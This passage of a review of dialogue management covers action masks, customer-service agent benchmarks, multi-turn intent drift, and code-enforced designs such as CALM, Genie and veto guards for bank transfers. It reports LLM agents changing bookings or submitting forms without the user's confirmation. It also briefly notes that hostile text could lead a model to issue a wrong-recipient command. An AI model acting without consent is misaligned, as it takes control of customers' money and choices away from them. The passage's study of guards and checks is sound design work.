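In these experiments, rules mostly made up for a shortage of data. NJFun could learn from 311 calls because its designers had left it little to learn. Lison's rules helped most when the statistical model had too few examples to estimate its parameters. Williams's dialler experiment provides the clearest evidence, because it compared the same learning method with and without rules at many amounts of data. The rules' advantage in success rate disappeared once there were enough simulated calls. This was also the only one of the four experiments to measure how much results varied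 between training runs.

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management in Large Domains* (2018) similarly reports that, in simulations, the same mask helped some learning methods and harmed others. In large domains, the paper's own method learned a nearly optimal policy from about 1,500 dialogues without needing masks.

More data can't correct a bad mask, because the policy never tries the actions the mask forbids. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) warns that poorly designed masks can lead to worse policies. Even a rule that looks sensible can block a useful action. In the Hybrid Code Networks experiment, one rule stopped the system from asking for a value it already had. If the system had misunderstood the user, it couldn't ask again to correct the stored value.

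A bank that uses an LLM has less need for rules that save training data, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of text. The bank's main reason to keep a mask is to guarantee that the model can't take forbidden actions. Williams's unrestricted dialler could learn that transferring a call without confirmation usually goes badly, but nothing prevented it from making such a transfer. None of the four studies reports how often an unrestricted policy did something its designers would have forbidden, so they don't show how much the bank would gain from the guarantee.

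## Which of the old problems do LLM agents still have?

Builders of the older systems struggled to make them understand what a customer said, keep track of it, repair mistakes and share control of the conversation. LLMs have largely solved the problem of understanding, at least when the customer types and the task is as narrow as a bank transfer. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports that GPT 5.1, when asked what a user currently wanted, was right 99% of the time after the user added a detail and 98% of the time after the user changed one.

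Speech is still harder than text for LLM agents. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, reports that voice agents do worse than text agents even in ideal conditions, and that realistic audio widens the gap. Most failures begin when the agent checks who is calling. If it mishears a name or an email address, every step that depends on finding the right account fails too, and some agents never recover. A bank that uses an LLM agent to answer the telephone therefore still needs the confirmation strategies that Skantze, Bohus and Rudnicky studied.

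### A simulated customer and a written policy

The best-known tests of LLM agents in customer service come from researchers at Sierra. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent takes the place of an employee at a shop or an airline, with a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. A second LLM plays a customer who wants something specific, such as a different flight. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the state that an annotator marked as correct.

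This method takes little effort, and fluent wording can't raise the score. But it doesn't measure how the agent reached the final state. An agent that changes a booking without asking the customer to agree can still pass if the customer wanted the change, though a bank would consider acting without consent a serious fault.

Yao and colleagues also repeated every task to measure consistency. They reported pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%.

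In the original test, only the agent could use tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers also have to act. For example, the agent can look up an account but must talk the customer through changing a setting on their phone. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. For the shop and the airline, the agent is scored on the database and must also have told the customer everything they needed to know, such as a flight time (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

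Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table gives recent results on τ²-bench from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* and Codesota's *Tau2-Bench*.

| Source | Tasks | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Telephone company | GLM-5.2 | 99.1% |
| Artificial Analysis | Telephone company | JT-35B-Flash | 99.1% |
| Artificial Analysis | Telephone company | GLM-4.7-Flash | 98.8% |
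| Shopot | Airline | Claude Fable 5 | 79.9% |
| Shopot | Airline | Ling 3.1 Flash | 79.3% |
| Shopot | Airline | Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7% |
| Codesota | Average of shop and airline | GLM-5 | 89.7% |
| Codesota | Average of shop and airline | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 81.2% |

Even small models now complete nearly every task at the telephone company, which was the new challenge in 2025. The airline scores are harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 costs about 92 cents per task and Ling 3.1 Flash about 3 cents, yet their scores differ by less than a point. When such different models all score near 80%, flaws in the tasks may be limiting the scores, as wrong labels did in MultiWOZ. Sierra has since corrected many of the original tasks, and Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* uses a cleaned set of airline tasks because it gives a more reliable estimate. The failures on the remaining 20% are therefore weak evidence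 that the best agents can't follow an airline's policy.

The simulated customer also affects the agent's score. In *clem*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) paired one agent, built on Qwen2.5-32B, with six models playing the customer in MultiWOZ booking tasks. The agent completed 42% of the bookings with the weakest customer and all of them with the strongest. Real customers vary too, so a score from one cooperative simulator is weak evidence of how an agent will cope with a customer who is confused or keeps contradicting themselves.

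### When the customer changes course

Tack and colleagues studied what happens when the user's wishes change during a conversation. They took problems with checkable answers and turned each one into a conversation. By the last message, the user has asked for exactly what the original problem asked, so the original checker can mark the final answer. In the earlier messages, the user reveals details gradually, gives some that they later correct, or starts with a related task. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change that to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table there.

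In the main experiment, each of the three kinds of change happened twice.

| Percentage correct | GPT 5.5, all at once | GPT 5.5, six changes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at once | Gemini 3.1 Pro, six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0 | 80.5 | 98.0 | 82.0 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Search | 65.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 40.0 |
| Software repair | 86.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

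The differences in software repair are at most three tasks out of 50, so they may be due to chance. The drop in maths is much clearer, because it comes from 200 problems that both models solve almost perfectly when they see the whole question at once.

Most of that drop comes from switching tasks. GPT 5.5 still solved 97.0% of the maths problems when two details were corrected and nothing else changed, but only 87.5% when the task was switched twice. GPT 5.1 showed the same pattern when stating what the user wanted, falling to 89% after one switch and 82% after two. An agent of this generation would therefore usually handle a correction such as "no, I meant Mwangi". It would be more likely to go wrong when a customer asks about a standing order, then decides to make a single payment instead and expects some of the details to carry over.

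Tack and colleagues also tried giving the model a perfect dialogue state by restating, at every turn, exactly what the user had asked for so far. On database queries with two switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the whole request at once. An accurate record therefore recovered two-thirds of the loss. The remaining loss was probably due to the outdated parts of the conversation, which the model still read alongside the correct state. A bank could build an excellent state tracker and still get wrong actions if the tracker's record is only more text for the model to read.

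### Why an early guess is hard to drop

An LLM can also go wrong when the user never changes their mind. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete requests into pieces. In one of their maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the LLM has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

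"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the request arrived in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces were listed in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the request had lost little information.

When a request came in pieces, the models lost more consistency than capability. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. The score on a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good runs and bad ones (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. Removing the deliberate randomness from text generation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's gap fell to about 3 points when it had the whole request at once, but stayed around 30 when the request came in pieces.

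The researchers attributed much of the trouble to early guesses. The models often attempted a full answer before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer even after they received the missing details. In the bank example, a model might respond to "send $100 to John" by describing a payment to John Abbott. That guess is now part of the transcript, and the model may treat it as something the customer said.

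These were models from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem persists in newer ones. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points when requests arrived in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and GPT-4o lost 19. Grok scored highest on complete requests but lost more points than Luna, so a model that is better at the task doesn't necessarily cope better when the request is spread over a conversation.

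Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies were causing the failures. In finished conversations, they replaced every one of those replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong.

Some failed conversations would succeed on a second try anyway. To account for this, the researchers regenerated the final answer in 40 conversations with a small model, Qwen3-14B, both with and without the edit. The edited versions scored 36 points higher on average, so retrying alone doesn't explain the benefit in those cases.

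Blanking the model's earlier replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions, and all five models improved. But it lowered scores by 13 points in programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code that the model still needed. The researchers also could not find the harmful replies with a simple rule such as "the latest ones matter most".

Deleting the model's old replies can remove information needed for a bank transfer, even though the transfer itself is a function call. If "Do you mean John Abbott?" becomes "Acknowledged", the customer's "yes" no longer refers to anything. Before removing the question, the bank's code would have to store the customer's answer in a recipient field, as the old frames did.

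Repeating the user's words helps only somewhat. When Laban and Hayashi restated everything the user had said so far at each turn, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 65%, still far below its 93% on complete requests. A single restatement at the end raised it to 77%, but a live system doesn't know in advance which message will be the last.

Training may work better. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used each model as its own teacher. The teacher copy saw the whole request, and the student copy learned to match its behaviour while receiving the same information over several turns. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the models can do the tasks but misread what users mean. That paper also argues that larger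 models alone won't solve the problem, and proposes a separate component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions.

These experiments may overstate the problem in today's best agents, because none of them included OpenAI's Astra. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to steer them as a new goal and lost sight of the original request, whereas Astra takes in new requirements without losing the overall task. A bank could check whether the model it plans to use has this problem by splitting its own customers' requests into pieces and testing the model on them.

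### Knowing when to ask

An agent can avoid guessing missing details by asking about them, but LLMs have been less reliable at deciding when to ask than at carrying out clear instructions.

CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, scores ordinary requests separately from ambiguous ones, which the agent has to clear up by checking the available information or asking the driver. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all three attempts in 80% of ordinary tasks but only 46% of ambiguous ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 66% and 36%. Both models are now several generations old, but they were already capable agents. The bank faces the same kind of ambiguous request when a customer has two payees called John.

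Older models show a similar weakness when compared with people. *The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, which found that LLMs do significantly less grounding than people. Baidya, Das and Gao also gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B real conversations between customers and human experts, cut off just before the expert's reply, and compared each model's reply with the expert's.

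The hardest conversations came from a product support line and averaged 120 turns. The study measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when the agent matches the expert perfectly and falls when the agent does something the expert didn't or omits something the expert did. GPT-4o scored 0.46 for its choice of conversational acts, such as asking a question or giving an instruction, and 0.14 for its choice of tools. The agents used tools more often than the experts and tended to copy retrieved text where the experts condensed it.

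Two experts would also disagree some of the time, so a low score doesn't prove the agent's choice was wrong. But when Baidya and colleagues told GPT-4o which acts the expert had chosen, the ratings of its replies on the support line rose by 22%. Telling it which tools the expert had used raised them by 26%. GPT-4o also did the rating, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests these models could often carry out a good next move they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

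In *LATENT-IM*, Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing choice inside the model. They used recordings in which one person guides another, for instance along a route on a map, and tried to predict whether the follower's next move would be an acknowledgement, a check of an instruction, an explanation, a question or a reply. Their predictor was a small network whose input was a speech model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the conversation.

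| How the next move was predicted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the most common move | 42% |
| GPT-4o, given the transcript and a few examples | 42% |
| Trained predictor using the transcript | 57% |
| Trained predictor using the speech model's activations | 60% |

The advantage over the best transcript-based predictor is only three points. The trained predictors beat GPT-4o by a larger margin, and GPT-4o did no better than always naming the most common move. The conversation and the speech model's activations evidently contain information about what a person would do next, but prompting an LLM doesn't necessarily extract it.

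Avsian and colleagues then used the predicted move to control the reply. As the model generated its words, they added a pattern associated with that move to its activations. The share of replies that made the same kind of move as the human follower rose from 34% to 47%, about the same as after conventional training on human replies. In effect, they restored the old division between a policy that picks the action and a generator that words it, but both parts are now inside the model.

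This is promising for deciding when to ask questions, but 47% is too low for a decision about money. Like Dokme and Heck's controller, the method needs access to the model's internals. A simpler option for payments is for the bank's code to count the matching payees and require a question whenever there are two.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

A bank that replaces its scripted system with an LLM agent may be misled if it asks customers whether they like the new one. *Exploring ReAct Prompting for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Elizabeth, Veyret et al., 2025) shows why. Twenty volunteers tried to find and book things in MultiWOZ's tourist domains, using either a system with a hand-written policy or an agent built on GPT-3.5, with 95 conversations for each system. Afterwards, they reported whether they had achieved all their goals and rated their satisfaction.

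| | Hand-written policy | GPT-3.5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 60.0% | 50.5% |
| Satisfaction | 54.1% | 65.5% |

The difference in success is only nine conversations and could be chance. But people preferred the LLM agent even though there is no sign that it was better at the task. The researchers attribute this preference to its fluent, polite and confident replies. The success figures come from the volunteers' own reports, so the volunteers were aware of the failures.

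GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so we can't infer from the study how often a current agent succeeds. It is more useful as evidence about people, who may rate an agent highly for pleasant wording even when it hasn't done what they wanted. A bank's customers could be even easier to mislead than the volunteers, who could see that no hotel had been booked. A customer whose $100 goes to the wrong John may give the agent full marks and discover the mistake a week later.

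Simulated users can err in the opposite direction. In the same study, a simulated user completed 83.8% of its tasks with the hand-written policy and 28.2% with the GPT-3.5 agent. With people, the 56-point gap shrank to fewer than ten points. The simulated gap was larger partly because the simulator's language understanding component misread the agent's free-form replies, which a person would have followed easily.

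Satisfaction is better evidence when the systems being compared complete the task equally often. In the MIMIC experiments, almost everyone found the cinema information they wanted with every version, so people's preference for MIMIC was evidence about the conversation itself. A bank should therefore first check in its records whether the right amount reached the right person, and compare ratings only between systems that get this right equally often.

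## What happens when the model interprets and code decides?

LLMs are now better at working out what a customer wants than at choosing what to do next. A bank could therefore use a model to interpret requests and keep ordinary code for deciding how to act on them.

The software company Rasa sells this design under the name CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models). Rasa says, "The LLM interprets what the user wants. The logic decides what happens next." Scripted control was already common in commercial products. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft that let developers build assistants as dialogue trees. A dialogue tree requires the developer to write out every turn the conversation might take, while CALM requires only the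 steps of the task.

### From message to commands

Older commercial systems usually sorted each message into one of a fixed list of intents. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) explain in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* why this became difficult as systems grew. Customers describe their situation in their own words, and someone who writes "I lost my wallet" could want to block a card or replace it. Most classifiers also ignored the earlier conversation, so the dialogue manager had to work out what a bare "yes" referred to.

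The shortest CALM flow for a money transfer has three steps: collect the recipient, collect the amount and start the transfer. The developer also gives each slot a type and writes the question used to fill it, but the flow doesn't describe what the customer might say.

When a message arrives, an LLM receives the transcript, the descriptions of the flows and the slots that the current flow needs. It generates a short list of commands, usually between one and three, from a choice of seven:

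| Command | What it requests |
|---|---|
| StartFlow | Begin a task |
| CancelFlow | Abandon the current task |
| SetSlot | Store a value |
| Clarify | Ask which of several tasks the customer means |
| KnowledgeAnswer | Answer a question from stored documents |
| ChitChat | Respond to small talk |
| HumanHandoff | Pass the conversation to an employee |

The model can use context to interpret very short replies. If the system asks a customer whether they are travelling in economy class and they answer "sadly", the model generates a command that sets the economy slot to true.

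Code then validates the commands and updates the conversation's state. Like RavenClaw, CALM keeps its active flows on a stack. The code runs the top flow until it needs something from the customer. Commands can set slots and add flows to the stack, but they can't directly remove or change a flow already there.

CALM also has repair patterns, which are flows for managing the conversation itself. They cover corrections, cancellations, interruptions, requests for clarification and the return to an unfinished task. Some commands and some conversation states trigger these patterns. Each pattern has a default version that developers can replace with their own.

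### One message, step by step

Suppose a customer has asked to send $55 to John and, when the flow prompts them to confirm, replies, "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" Bocklisch and colleagues give the commands for this message, and the later steps follow from their description of the stack and the patterns.

1. The LLM generates two commands, SetSlot(amount, 45) and StartFlow(check_balance).
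2. Code validates them. It can check, for instance, that the amount is a number and that a flow called check_balance exists.
3. Code changes the amount to 45. Because the slot already had a value, the repair pattern for corrections runs and tells the customer that the amount is now $45.
4. Code puts the balance flow on top of the transfer flow. The balance flow looks up the figure, reports it and leaves the stack.
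5. The transfer flow is on top again. The pattern for resumed tasks can mention this to the customer, and the flow then asks them to confirm $45 to John and waits.

The developer of the transfer flow didn't have to write anything about corrections or balance questions, but a correction can make an earlier check out of date. In a longer version of the flow, the code checks the customer's funds after collecting the amount and before asking for confirmation. If the customer then raises the amount from $100 to $110, the code has only checked for $100. Either the correction has to send the flow back to that check, or the payment software has to repeat it.

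### How well does it work?

Bocklisch and colleagues built an assistant for a travel rewards bank account twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with an intent classifier. They wrote 71 test conversations, averaging 7.8 turns each. The CALM version passed 68 (95.8%) and the classifier version passed 34 (47.9%). In the largest category of tests, the CALM version passed all 24 and the classifier version passed 22. On the other 47 tests, the CALM version passed 44 and the classifier version passed 12. The CALM version also needed fewer lines of code and data, 1,169 compared with 1,713.

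Rasa's staff wrote both systems and the tests, and used the tests to guide development. The tests follow different paths through a conversation but don't vary the wording of the same request. The pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would misread real customers. Lines of code are also a poor measure of effort, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment compared CALM only with the older classifier, so it can't show whether CALM does better than an LLM agent that chooses its own actions.

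Rasa's *Cut AI Assistant Costs by 77.8% with Business Logic-Enhanced LLMs* (2024) compares CALM with such an agent. Rasa took a travel assistant from a tutorial for LangGraph, a framework for building LLM agents, and rebuilt it in CALM. Both versions used GPT-4. Rasa sent the LangGraph version the same customer messages in five conversations, and only one was free of problems. The agent sometimes booked the wrong flight, and it once offered a hotel stay from April 22 to April 20. The CALM version passed all of the automated tests Rasa used to check whether it followed the flows.

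CALM cost an average of $0.04 per message and took 2.1 seconds, compared with $0.10 and 7.4 seconds for LangGraph. That is a saving of about 60% across all the conversations. The 77.8% saving in the title applies only to conversations in which the customer changed their mind. The company tested its own product against a tutorial example in five conversations, so the results don't show how a well-built agent would have done.

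Researchers outside Rasa tested a related design in *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026). They compared two agents that guide people who teach a robot by demonstration. One relied on a single long prompt. In the other, an LLM named the action the operator intended, code checked whether the robot's current state allowed it, and a second LLM call worded the reply. They tested six open models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

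The version with code chose the right action more often on average for every model, but the gain ranged from 30 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 1 point for Qwen3 14B with reasoning on. In the scenario with repeated demonstrations, adding the code lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 93% to 83% and raised that of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 17% to only 21%. Code that checks an action against the robot's state can't help much when the model has misread what the operator wants. The extra model call also added between 2 and 45 seconds to each reply.

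Excluding the weakest model, the two configurations that gained least from the code were already among the most accurate without it. A bank with a strong model might therefore gain little accuracy from this design, although all six models are small by current standards.

In *ADL*, Zeng and Yan (2025) compare CALM's code for removing a payee and blocking a card with versions in their own language, where a developer can describe the whole procedure in a prompt. They conclude that CALM gives finer control but is worse at handling situations its developers didn't foresee. They ran no benchmark and leave open which approach works better.

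### Forms instead of steps

Joshi and colleagues at Stanford gave code the same authority in a system called Genie, but developers don't have to list steps in order. They write a worksheet, similar to a web form, that lists the fields, the type of value each one accepts, when it applies and the action to take once the form is complete.

In Genie, an LLM turns each message into changes to the worksheets. Code then answers any question the user has asked, checks whether a value needs confirming, runs any action that is ready and asks for the first missing field. An LLM then words the reply that the code has chosen. Genie doesn't need CALM's stack. Lam and Joshi explain in *Evaluation of Task-Oriented Agents* that the code scans the worksheets for unfinished requests, so a user can move between questions and tasks in any order.

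Unlike Rasa, the Stanford group tested its system, Genie, against an LLM agent with real users. The researchers randomly assigned 62 people to use either Genie or an agent in which GPT-4 Turbo chose its own function calls. Each person tried to book a restaurant, submit a support ticket or enrol in two courses. Genie also used GPT-4 Turbo, and both systems had the same tool for searching the databases.

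| Tasks completed | GPT-4 Turbo agent | Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| Course enrolment | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| Support ticket | 0.0% | 80.0% |

In all three tasks, the GPT-4 Turbo agent sometimes submitted a form too early or without asking for confirmation. The differences are large, even with only about ten people in each group. But the researchers judged their own system's conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo is much less capable than the agents that now complete nearly every telephone company task in τ²-bench.

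Genie's model interpreted 91.4% of messages correctly. If errors were independent, only 41% of average-length conversations (about ten turns) would have contained no misreading. Yet people completed 82.8% of their tasks. Clustered or harmless errors probably explain part of the gap, but users could also correct the system, because Genie restates the question it is answering and asks for confirmation before any action with side effects.

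The researchers also tested Genie on three difficult tasks from STAR, a collection of recorded conversations in which a person plays the system and follows a flow chart. The scores are F1 for the next action, from 0 to 100.

| | Bank | Trip | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with the rules in its prompt | 55.1 | 42.7 | 82.5 |
| Genie with GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| Genie with GPT-4 Turbo | 82.5 | 83.4 | 92.7 |

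The version without worksheets received the dialogue state from the dataset, so it didn't have to work out what the user had said so far. It still chose the wrong next action far more often than Genie did with a smaller model.

### Programs that advise and programs that models write

*AnyTOD* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gave code less authority. A developer writes the task as a program, and a language model keeps a record of what the user wants and what each side has done. The program uses this record to recommend the next actions, but the model makes the final choice and can pick an action the program didn't recommend. The researchers allowed this because people in real conversations often depart from the written procedure.

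On STAR tasks from domains absent from its training, their 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.3 without recommendations and 68.0 with them. Task-specific programs and additional training data raised the score to 70.7. When the researchers trained the model on the tasks they tested it on, recommendations lowered its score from 75.4 to 73.3. This fits the earlier experiments, in which rules helped most when training data was scarce.

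The model could overrule the program, but it had learned to depend on the program's recommendations and was also poor at rejecting bad ones. When the researchers gave it one to three wrong recommendations at each turn, its score fell to 35.0, slightly below the 39.3 it scored without any recommendations.

STAR also gives credit for matching what the person playing the system did, even when that person ignored the flow chart. This makes it a poor test for a bank, which wants the agent to ask for confirmation even when a human employee might not.

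*CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for experts who don't program. The expert draws the task as a graph, and GPT-4o converts the graph into code for NVIDIA's guardrail software. During the conversation, a smaller model fills in the slots and the code normally chooses the next action. If a slot changes, the code clears the results of every later step that depends on it. In the bank's case, the code would repeat the funds check after a correction.

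CoDial scored 58.5 on STAR without training on the dataset, while a system that put the flow chart in GPT-3.5's prompt scored 53.5. To isolate the effect of the code, the researchers then removed the part that chose the next action and let GPT-4o-mini choose from a simplified flow chart. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 47.0%. This is better evidence for letting code decide than the comparison with the separately built GPT-3.5 system, because the model and the tasks stayed the same.

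The results on MultiWOZ were less favourable:

| System | Successful conversations |
|---|---|
| Flow chart in the prompt | 72.5% |
| CoDial | 54.6% |
| CoDial with the correct dialogue state | 75.3% |

The 2022 AnyTOD paper reports a 24.4% success rate on MultiWOZ, though Shayanfar and colleagues, citing a later version, give 47.6%. MultiWOZ has no flow chart, and its users often combine several tasks, which CoDial wasn't built for. But much of CoDial's trouble came from misreadings, since giving it the correct dialogue state raised its success rate by about 21 points without any change to the rules.

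CoDial introduces another source of error because an LLM writes the rules. The code from Gemini 2.0 Flash needed manual repairs before it could be tested. A bank can at least inspect and test that code before any customer uses it. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) also keeps the workflow in code, but lets the model reason freely within each step.

### Counting only the customer's own words

An agent can treat its own guess as something the customer said, as the experiments with split-up requests showed. GRACE, a system for company websites, has a rule against this. *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes an estate agency that wants to learn each visitor's budget, preferred location, requirements and contact details. GRACE marks each of these goals as complete or incomplete, and only something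 the visitor said can complete a goal.

For example, suppose a visitor asks about a house and the system answers that it costs €325,000. The system can then ask, "Is €325,000 around the budget you had in mind?" But the budget remains incomplete until the visitor replies, because the figure came from the company.

GRACE chooses its next question by the importance of each unfinished goal, but first rules out questions that would bother the visitor too much. It rates each question 0, 0.5 or 1 for relevance (R), burden (B), repetition (D) and privacy sensitivity (P), and calculates:

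U = 0.4R − 0.2B − 0.2D − 0.2P

GRACE can ask a question only if U is at least zero. A first question about budget might score 1 for relevance, 0.5 for privacy and 0 for the rest, which gives 0.3. A repeated request for a telephone number might score 0.5 each for relevance and burden, and 1 each for repetition and privacy. That gives −0.3, so GRACE wouldn't make the request.

González and Díaz, who work for the company that makes GRACE, tested it in 34 scripted conversations with estate agency and cleaning customers. The full record was right after 101 of 119 visitor messages (84.9%) and at the end of 32 conversations. They didn't test any other system for comparison.

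One visitor wrote, "I need three bedrooms and a swimming pool," and GRACE marked the budget as complete. The evidence came from the visitor, but the system attached it to the wrong goal. GRACE's rules also prevent a completed goal from becoming incomplete again. The researchers report that it followed this rule 100% of the time, which means that a goal completed by mistake stays complete.

A bank could adopt the rule about evidence without the rule against reopening goals. Its code would accept a recipient or a confirmation only if it could identify the customer's message that supplied it. The code would reject a name that came only from the model, such as "John Abbott", but the customer could still change their mind.

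### What the code can guarantee

If the flow is correct, a system like CALM can't skip steps, take them out of order or invent new ones. Bocklisch and colleagues add that a malicious user can't use the model to override the flow, because no command can rewrite it. Hostile text could still lead the model to generate a valid command with the wrong recipient.

The code also can't check whether a command matches what the customer meant. If the model turns "fifteen dollars" into 50, the flow will run every step correctly and send $50.

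Reading the details back gives the customer a chance to catch the error. The wording should come from a fixed template, since CALM's optional LLM rephrasing can change the meaning of a message. But when the customer replies in free text, the model interprets that reply too, so the flow guarantees only that no money moves until the model has generated a command that sets the confirmation slot to true.

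A button can remove the model from this step. In the banking example that Zeng and Yan reproduce, customers can confirm that they want a new card by pressing a button that carries the command to set the slot. For a payment, the button would need to appear beside the stored amount and recipient.

An assistant can interpret a customer's "yes" correctly and still make a payment too soon. In one of Rasa's test conversations, the customer confirms a transfer of $50 to Justin and asks in the same message whether there are any fees. The assistant answers that there are none, then immediately completes the transfer. If there had been a $20 fee, the customer would have had no chance to reconsider. The developer could prevent this by having the flow answer the question first and then ask for confirmation again.

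## What happens when the model decides and code can veto?

In CALM and Genie, the model only interprets what the customer says. Under a veto, the model also chooses the next step, and code blocks a proposed tool call only when it breaks a rule. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) distinguishes calls to a forbidden tool, calls whose conditions are unmet, and calls that involve something the user has no right to. A bank's agent is supposed to make transfers, so most of the bank's rules will concern the conditions for making them.

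### One refused transfer

Before each transfer, the bank's code could run a guard like this:

```
check_transfer(call):
    if not record.identity_verified:
        refuse "Verify the customer's identity first."
    if bank.balance(call.account) < call.amount:
        refuse "The account does not hold enough money."
    if record.confirmed != (call.amount, call.recipient, call.account):
        refuse "Read the details back and ask the customer to confirm."
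    record.confirmed = nothing
    allow
```

Suppose a customer has logged in and asked to send $100 to John Abbott from a savings account holding $240. The model generates the transfer call without reading the details back. The first two checks pass, but the third fails because the customer hasn't confirmed the details. The code blocks the transfer and records the refusal in the transcript as the result of the call. The model then asks the customer to confirm. When the customer agrees, the code stores the confirmed amount, recipient and account. The model generates the same call again, and it passes all three checks.

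The guard erases the confirmation before the money leaves, so if the payment software then times out, the model can't use the same "yes" to pay John twice. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard. Its guard records each action before running it and doesn't automatically retry one whose outcome is unknown.

The guard must also refuse when information is missing, for instance because the balance lookup has failed. This is easier if the developer writes rules as conditions that must hold. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *NOMOS* that a ban such as "no transfers from a frozen account" silently allows the transfer when the account's status is unknown, while "the account must be active" blocks it.

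The model may keep proposing the same call, so the bank needs a limit. For example, after three refusals for the same reason, the code could stop the attempt and pass the conversation to an employee, along with the list of refused calls. It should count refusals separately for each reason, because a legitimate payment may fail the identity check and then the confirmation check.

The wording of the refusal affects how often the model gets stuck. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on the customer service tasks of τ²-bench. The guard blocked 983 calls when its message stated only that the call had not run, and 719 when the message named the broken rule and added a hint. With the more detailed message, the models also met the missing requirement and completed the action more often, in 9.1% of cases instead of 5.5%. That rate is still low, but in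 more than half of the refusals, repeating the call could never have worked because the action was already done, the policy ruled it out, or only the customer could use the tool.

A veto also comes late, when the model may already have told the customer that everything is ready. The system in *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks missing steps and prompts the agent to complete them before proposing the final call. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), some rules block a forbidden request before the agent starts planning.

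### Removing an action or rejecting it

The theory behind such guards comes partly from shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning. A shield is a monitor that keeps a learning program from breaking a formal safety rule. It can remove unsafe actions before the program chooses, as an action mask does, or check the chosen action and replace it if unsafe.

If a policy simply drew again after each rejection, both methods would give the same result. Let p_i be the probability of a permitted action i, and q the total probability of the forbidden ones. The policy may pick i on the first draw, or on the second after one rejection, and so on:

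p_i + q p_i + q² p_i + … = p_i / (1 − q)

A mask gives action i the same probability. The only difference is the time spent on rejected draws. If the forbidden actions have a total probability of 0.50, as in the earlier masking example, a policy limited to three draws would run out of attempts 12.5% of the time (0.5³).

After a veto, an LLM agent draws its next action from a different distribution, because the refusal is now in its transcript. This can help it find a better action, but doesn't always. In Sankar and colleagues' test, 30% of the next attempts after a refusal without an explanation were the same call, which was refused again, compared with 22% when the refusal included an explanation. A veto also leaves a record of every forbidden call the model proposed, which a mask would hide.

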